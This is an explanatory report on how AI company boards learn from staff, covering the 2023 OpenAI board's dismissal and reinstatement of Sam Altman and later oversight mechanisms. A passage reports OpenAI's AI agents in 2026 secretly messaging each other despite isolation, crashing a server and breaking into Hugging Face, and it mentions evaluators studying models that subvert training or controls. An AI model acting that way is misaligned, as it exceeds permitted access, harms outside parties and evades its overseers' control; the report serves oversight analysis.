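
About two years after the event, a lawyer read out the list and McCauley said yes to each item, so her answers may not reflect how much each one mattered at the time. Only the India test and GPT-4 Turbo clearly reached the directors through employees, and the directors had seen most of the rest for themselves.

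Toner said in a podcast, quoted by Fortune (2024), that the directors took so long to act because Altman could always give an innocent explanation for each incident. After years of this, she said, all four directors who dismissed him had stopped believing him. People who already distrust a chief executive need less evidence from employees to be convinced, but they are also more likely to overlook flaws in that evidence.

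### Whether anyone restricted contact with staff

The released testimony describes no rule against directors talking to employees and no request from Altman that they avoid doing so. This is weak evidence that neither existed, because the court unsealed only parts of the depositions.

The closest thing to a restriction is an email exchange from April 2023, which Toner described under oath. Altman wrote to the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably leave the board. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner replied that this was not disqualifying under the test the board had agreed on, which ruled out only close involvement with companies training their own advanced models.

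Brockman then gave a different reason, that communication inside the company had become difficult because D'Angelo was both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to discuss the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed him. She later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor.

Brockman may have had a point, because an employee who heard from D'Angelo about a software fault could not easily tell whether he was speaking as a customer who wanted it fixed or as a director asking how the company was run. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him from the board, because he had become a more active director since seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in 2022. Altman did not raise the matter with D'Angelo, which supports her view, though Altman may just have been avoiding an awkward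 conversation. If she was right, a director could risk his seat by being too active inside the company, even without a written rule against it.

Employees seem to have been afraid too. BNN Bloomberg (2023) quoted a person familiar with the directors' thinking as saying that staff approached them warily because they feared the consequences if Altman found out. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reported that Toner, in the podcast, described two executives who suddenly told the directors about experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. She was probably referring to Sutskever and to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

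### From a conversation to a 52-page memo

Murati had first taken her complaints to Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes a September 2022 document in which she criticised constant panic, shifting priorities and his habit of moving people between projects. She asked him to raise his concerns about her work with her directly, so that she would not hear of them from others.

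A year later Sutskever contacted Toner and told her he had serious concerns about Altman. Toner testified that the dismissal began with that conversation. Sutskever then also talked with D'Angelo and McCauley.

Murati also spoke to the independent directors, but accounts differ on who made the first approach. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she approached the board in the weeks before the dismissal. Murati has since said that the board asked for feedback and she gave it. Both accounts may be partly true, for instance if Sutskever suggested that the directors call her. An employee who answers a director's question takes less risk than one who volunteers information, and she can defend herself more easily if the chief executive finds out.

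One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever wanted the directors to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

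He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it might leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." Disappearing messages protect a source, but they make it harder for directors to reread a claim, compare it with later answers or show a lawyer what they relied on. The memo did not stay secret, since it later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

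In a section of the memo titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", Sutskever wrote that Diane Yoon, a senior personnel executive, was present at meetings between Murati and Altman. A chief executive might bring a personnel executive into a dispute as a neutral witness, or to make a subordinate nervous. The title shows that Sutskever favoured the second explanation. Either way, Yoon had heard what both of them said, so she was an obvious person to ask. Sutskever did not speak to her, and he did not remember the directors discussing whether to do so.

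### How much of the memo was second-hand

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever and asked where each claim had come from. The table lists six of the claims, and its last column names the people who were in a position to know about them.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Who could have confirmed or denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman had to leave Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer | Lightcap, then people at Y Combinator |
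| The payments company Stripe had in effect dismissed Brockman | Murati | Brockman, Stripe |
| Altman misreported the view of Jason Kwon, another executive, on safety review | Murati and her screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, who later left for Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Partly Murati's screenshots | Yoon |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Pachocki |

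Sutskever had not checked with Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon or Yoon. He said it "didn't occur" to him because he fully believed Murati. A director who counted these claims as separate reports against Altman would have counted Murati's account several times.

In the memo, Sutskever recommended that the directors test his claims by talking to two other employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew and Ryder, and as far as he knew, nobody had spoken to Welinder.

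The claim about Kwon is the most useful one to examine because it concerned safety and Murati had documents. She knew first-hand that Altman had told her the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Kwon knew first-hand what he had told Altman. Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of either conversation. Eddy also asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the safety board, and he said he did not know. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed that review, he said that in 2023 he had thought he knew, but only from second-hand information.

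The claim proved sounder than his method. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that, in video testimony the jury saw in May 2026, Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal department. This is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, but she needed Kwon's account to know it was false. The directors could have asked both Murati and Kwon for their accounts in 2023 and kept a record of the answers.

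Sutskever told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He said second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but as an invitation to investigate further. He did not withdraw his accusations, and when she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He had some reason to please OpenAI, because he thought it was probably paying his legal fees and he still owned shares in it, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. But there is also a reason to believe his answers, since they made him look careless.

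In her testimony, Murati accused Altman of telling different people opposite things and of "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she called her concerns "completely management related" and had wanted him back after his dismissal. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she too has an interest in the matter.

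An employee can give the board true evidence against a chief executive without wanting him dismissed. Sutskever thought dismissal was right, whereas Murati had asked Altman to lead more clearly and stop undermining her. Directors who hear a complaint like hers should ask what the employee thinks the board should do, and whether the employee would repeat the complaint to colleagues if the board acted.

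### The dismissal and the return

On 16 November Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. In a public statement the next day, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

Sutskever thought employees would not feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, and a person quoted in The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) said the directors had not foreseen how quickly staff would rally to Altman. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

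That weekend the executive team met the directors and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since the charity's purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to survive, but her answer gave employees little reason to stay. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

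Fortune (2023) reported on Sunday 19 November that Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were all pressing the board to resign and bring Altman back. Murati had been the memo's source for the views of Kwon, Lightcap and others. If the directors had interviewed Kwon and Lightcap before the dismissal, they might have learned whether the memo was right and whose side the two would take.

Murati was in the most awkward position, because she was both the board's choice to run the company and one of its main sources, and she was exchanging messages with Altman through the night. She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and would not change their minds. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She said Murati had been "strikingly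 unsupportive" and had no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and everyone else who wanted to leave. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed on Monday. He later testified that he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

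The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley resigned and Sutskever lost his seat, which left D'Angelo as the only one of the six directors still on the board. During the negotiations, Altman asked for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, and the directors refused.

### OpenAI's account

The new board appointed two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review of the dismissal, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but no full report.

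According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. The directors had given their reasons accurately in public and acted within their broad discretion. But they had acted hastily, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

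WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not clear him of dishonesty. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to, and the summary does not discuss the incidents individually or state whether he had lied. WilmerHale also found that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety. This seems to contradict McCauley, since three of her six incidents involved safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors thought Altman had misled people about the reviews, without necessarily thinking the products were dangerous.

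Critics have questioned the review's independence. McCauley testified that she had doubts about Taylor because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board and, as she recalled, Taylor had said he had known Altman for a very long time. Zilis complained that the public never learned what the firm had really found. Sutskever, whom the reviewers interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

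OpenAI's other main argument is that the people who worked most closely with Altman wanted him back. In December 2023 a spokesperson pointed out that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for his return and the board's resignation. This support does not settle whether he had been candid with the directors. Executives can prefer keeping a chief executive who sometimes misleads them to letting the company collapse, as Murati apparently did.

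Altman testified in May 2026 that he was honest and trustworthy, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He blamed "misunderstandings", criticised the way the board had removed him, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations, which is believable because the directors had kept the memo from him and had not asked him to respond.

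The jury sided with OpenAI in Musk's case, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jurors had to decide whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, as Local News Matters explains, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach. They did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman or whether he had lied to the board.

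### Why the dismissal failed

The directors reversed their decision to fire Altman after most of the staff threatened to leave, but they still refused to clear him. They had remained convinced of the decision on Sunday night, and nothing that emerged between Friday and Tuesday showed that they had been wrong about him. Weak evidence is a common explanation for the reversal, and the memo gives it some support, but the directors did not rely on the memo alone. Better evidence would have helped only if they had been willing to show it to others.

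Stronger first-hand evidence might still have won over a few important people. If Kwon himself had told the directors that Altman had misreported him, they could have reminded Kwon of this when he asked for Altman's return. Sutskever might also have held out longer if he had been sure of the facts himself, though the reason he gave for changing sides was the danger to the company, not doubt about the memo.

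The board was unfair to dismiss Altman without a hearing, and it lost support as a result. In their letter, employees attacked the process the board had used to remove Altman and Brockman, and Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Toner answers that the directors had listened to Altman's explanations for years. That is a fair reply about ChatGPT or the startup fund, which they had already discussed with him or could have, but not about Murati's claims, which he had no chance to answer before they dismissed him.

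The directors could have held a short hearing without giving Altman weeks to organise. They could have secured the documents, called him to a meeting on the Friday morning, put the GPT-4 Turbo claim and two or three others to him, and adjourned for a few hours to check his answers with Kwon and Yoon. He would probably have telephoned his allies during the break, but they were going to hear from him that evening anyway. The directors could then have told employees that they had listened to him before dismissing him, though this alone would probably not have stopped Microsoft's offer or the employees' letter.

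The directors also consulted few people. BNN Bloomberg's source mentions "some senior executives", but the testimony identifies only Sutskever and Murati. At General Motors in 1992, John Smale gathered information from about two dozen executives with the whole board's support. OpenAI's directors could not easily do the same, because two of the six board members were the people they were asking about.

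Each further interview risked a leak to Altman. If McGrew, Ryder, Welinder, Yoon, Kwon and Lightcap each had a 10 per cent chance of telling him, the chance that at least one would do so was 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶), which is high if a leak would end the inquiry. With only McGrew and Ryder, whom the memo recommended, it was 19 per cent. That would have been a reasonable risk to take to check Murati's account, particularly as neither man was the subject of a disputed claim in the table.

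Fear of a leak also explains the secrecy. According to Silicon UK, Toner said that if Altman had known in advance, he would have done everything he could to undermine the board before it could dismiss him. She may well have been right, given how quickly he won support afterwards. Secrecy allowed four directors to sign the document before he could stop them, but it also left no senior executive, investor or partner ready to defend the decision on Friday evening.

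The directors had less reason to keep their evidence secret after they removed Altman. They could have described the startup fund, the India test and the ChatGPT release in one page without quoting Murati. They may have feared a lawsuit, and the GPT-4 Turbo claim would have identified her as its source. But saying that Altman was "not consistently candid" gave 750 people almost no evidence to weigh against his version. By the time the directors might have explained themselves, people were arguing about whether the company would survive.

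The remaining explanation is that the board lacked the power to enforce its decision. It could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft was offering jobs to the whole staff. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Lightcap estimated in a text message that it would cost about $25 billion to pay employees for their shares, excluding Sutskever's $4 billion. That averages about $33 million each for 750 people, though the real holdings must have been very unequal. Toner thought employees backed Altman because others had presented the company's destruction as the only alternative.

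This explains the timing of the reversal better than any other account. The directors' power depended partly on whom they had persuaded beforehand, although even with perfect evidence and a fair hearing, they might still have lost to Microsoft and most of their own employees. If Murati had told staff on the Friday night what she had told the directors, and said that she would stay and run the company, some of those 750 people might have waited before signing. The directors had relied on her for evidence and then for leadership, apparently without making sure that she was willing to provide both.

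## Staff access to directors at AI companies after 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied mainly on two executives for information they could not get themselves. Since then OpenAI has made one committee of directors responsible for safety, and California has required large AI companies to pass certain employees' warnings to their boards. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outside evaluators work in their offices.

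### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has had two boards since October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity with its own board, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, made up of part-time directors, oversees how the company develops and releases its models.

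The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained promises about this committee before deciding not to oppose the reorganisation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them. The committee can require safety measures, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety.

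These rights put Kolter in the same position as the company's directors, who mostly read what management has written. Another clause could give the committee more access to staff. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the company to give the foundation reasonable access to its employees without charge. If the company and the foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

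The clause seems to be mainly about practical help, such as borrowing engineers or using OpenAI's models. But a committee member could also cite it to question the person who ran a safety test, and Altman could not refuse on his own authority. A director's ordinary right under Delaware law covers only records. The memorandum does not promise that such a conversation would be private, and it gives employees no matching right to contact the committee.

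In March 2024, OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings about Altman's dismissal, along with an anonymous hotline that employees could use to make reports on their own initiative. The announcement did not specify who would read the reports. If they go to someone who works for Altman, the hotline does not give employees direct access to directors.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who opposed the reorganisation, quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had held up releases on other occasions, and he recalled no resistance from the company. But the campaign found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee with oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI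 that "ensures safety".

Such a committee might need to hear about problems like those at OpenAI in 2026. In July, the company's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a security test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

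Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the committee heard about any of this. A director who had called the team in May might have learned nothing useful, because the team did not yet see a danger. By 7 July, a director who regularly talked to the people running the tests could have heard about the crashed server and asked why testing was resuming.

That director would have needed enough knowledge to see why the question mattered. Paul Christiano, who has that knowledge, joined the committee in September 2026. He is a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is unlikely to accept a reassuring answer just because an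 engineer sounds confident. If he stays off the company's board, he also fills the second foundation-only seat that the agreements required by late October.

### Anthropic and companies with an owner above

At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, as Fortune reported when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. An employee with doubts about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can therefore look for a director whose seat he does not control. The employee could also go to the trustees, but their power is to choose directors, so they would have to pass the concern on to the board.

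Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and the head of the lab answers to executives there. Alphabet's guidelines let its directors approach any employee "as needed", including DeepMind researchers. But the directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and many other operations, so the lab will get only part of their attention.

Meta's guidelines also encourage directors to talk to managers. But Mark Zuckerberg is the company's chairman and chief executive and controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Elon Musk has similar control of xAI. Directors at either company can still learn a great deal from staff and argue with the controlling shareholder about it, but they cannot expect to overrule him.

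### California's reporting channel

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting process. It is for employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers.

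The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

The fixed schedule is the best part of this design, because directors receive the reports without having to ask for them and so reveal a suspicion. But quarterly reporting is slow. A warning that arrives at a random point in a 90-day quarter waits 45 days on average, and has a one-in-three chance of waiting more than 60. OpenAI's agents took about two months to go from exchanging messages to attacking another company.

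Under the exception for accused officers, the company does not have to show the chief executive a report about himself, but the exception does not forbid anyone to tell him about it. The other officers still receive the report, and most of them work for him. A board could address this by having an independent director open any report that names an officer and decide who else sees it.

The channel is for warnings about dangerous models, so much of what the directors heard in 2023 would not have qualified. Altman's silence about owning the startup fund posed no catastrophic risk, and setting executives against each other is bad management but not a public danger. Nor would the channel cover a finance chief who knows that the board has seen false figures, because that person is not a safety employee. A board still has to make its own inquiries to learn whether its chief executive is honest.

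### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI risk evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups.

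In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules in force at the time. They added that while they worked on the investigation, OpenAI was still writing its policies for it.

The three gave different accounts of the reasons they had heard for the firings. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety told Korbak the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. Korbak said the reason, given only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting,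 had asked IT to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reports. In a statement quoted by CBS News (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

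The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations, and it may have good reason not to, since a description could reveal the information it wants to protect. The researchers have an interest in saying they suffered for acting on principle. Both sides may be partly right, for instance if the three broke a written rule that managers had let others ignore.

Balesni's case is the most relevant to boards. He was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so humans can monitor it. According to the letter, he did so "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the company's top executives). If this is accurate, he had contact with directors that most employees lack, and he still lost his job. The letter does not name the directors, but they know whether the conversations took place and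 what they encouraged him to do.

The letter also mentions rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which it says OpenAI never raised with the three. Whether or not the rumours are true, an employee who works with directors may receive confidential board material, and can then face suspicion that colleagues who never met a director do not. A director who starts such a relationship should tell the employee in writing what the employee may keep, what they may pass on, and to whom.

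The committee has the standing to look into the case, because the researchers argue that the freedom to raise concerns is itself a safety mechanism. It could read the investigation file and compare what the three did with the policies in force at the time. It could also check whether OpenAI punished other employees for similar conduct. Its members could then choose for themselves whom to interview from the same teams, and ask them privately what they would now hesitate to report.

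Colleagues may be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds. They know that three people who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, but they cannot see the evidence, so they must guess which conversations are safe. The researchers asked OpenAI to clearly explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. A published rule would probably reassure staff more than the memo does.

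Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. A review by the committee would still be self-policing, though by directors who do not work for Altman. It would carry more weight if the committee published its conclusions, even in brief form.

### Outside evaluators in the office

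An evaluator who works inside an AI company can learn what its staff know without depending on the chief executive for a salary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially.

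Altman promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The table shows three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Team | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research |
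| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own training or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Some of its staff for six weeks | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception |

The terms for Apollo and Transluce come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

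OpenAI's evaluators work under a contact policy much like those some chief executives impose on directors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to complain to the team about her managers would therefore have to let the company know first.

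None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. She values such interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

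Companies also limit what evaluators publish. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed evidence. Apollo has a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

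This reason for secrecy does not apply to the company's own directors, who owe it a duty of confidentiality. They can ask to see the full version, and they can meet the evaluators without management present, as audit committees do with outside auditors. METR's staff could then tell them which employees had been most helpful and where the evaluators had met resistance, which a published report is unlikely to include.

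An audit committee decides whether to keep the auditor, whereas an evaluator's six-week or four-month pilot ends unless the company renews it. An evaluator that hopes to return therefore has some reason not to quarrel with the executives who admitted it. That pressure would be weaker if the safety committee chose the evaluators and decided on renewals.

Evaluators study models and safety practices, and nobody has asked them to judge whether Altman or Amodei is candid with the board. They can still supply facts that help directors check what management says. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. A director could compare those numbers, and the dates, with what management told the board in July.

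### What directors could do with a warning

OpenAI's directors in 2023 chose the most drastic response available, dismissing the chief executive. A committee that can delay a model has a milder one, which makes weaker evidence useful. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

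which means that *p* has to exceed *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that delaying a model for a month brings a benefit of 20 if the warning is true and does harm of 4 if it is false. The directors should delay if they think the warning is at least 17 per cent likely to be true. Dismissing the chief executive might bring a benefit of 60 if the warning is true and do harm of 40 if it is false. The directors should then be at least 40 per cent sure that the warning is true before dismissing him or her. A single report that raises their estimate from 10 to 31 per cent justifies a delay but not a dismissal, and they can use the month to talk to more employees.

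Delay does not help much if the chief executive is the problem, because he will still be preparing the next model and the next board papers. The directors then need the power to remove him and to stay in office afterwards. At OpenAI the foundation can replace the company's directors, but in September 2026 every foundation director except Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board. Altman sat on both boards. An employee who appealed to the foundation over the company board's handling of a complaint would be appealing to mostly the same people.

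At Anthropic, the trust elects most of the directors, so a board that dismissed Amodei would not have to fear that the founders would vote out its majority. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, hold a single share through a company, and that share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune. If Amodei left that company too, the other six would keep control until it had had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

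If staff told Anthropic's directors that Amodei had hidden a failed safety test and the directors dismissed him, the other founders could disagree and use their votes against the board's plans for years. The directors would therefore benefit from finding out early what the other founders know, especially since some of them may also be the best witnesses. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can change, so the directors cannot treat its protection as permanent.

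Even a board with secure legal power needs people to build the models. The best AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that this scarcity gives them enormous leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also claim some credit for OpenAI's support of a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

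It is uncertain how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to political pressure and a series of safety incidents. But a researcher whom several rivals would readily hire has less to fear from a chief executive than a vehicle maker's head of engineering does. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

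The protection is greatest for the employees a company most needs to keep, who may not be the ones who know about a particular danger. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni during a shortage of researchers, and after 394 of its employees had signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Directors should therefore seek out the people who run tests and read the logs, as well as the famous scientists, who can usually make themselves heard.

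Some employees are taking their worries to reporters. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. These employees may also have raised their worries with directors. If they have not, a director could invite them to.

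Researchers' bargaining power can also work against a board, as it did in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Directors who plan to act on a warning need to know which researchers would stay, but can hardly ask openly without revealing the plan. They are less likely to provoke mass resignations if they only delay a model, because everyone keeps their job and a researcher who disagrees can wait a month before deciding whether to resign.
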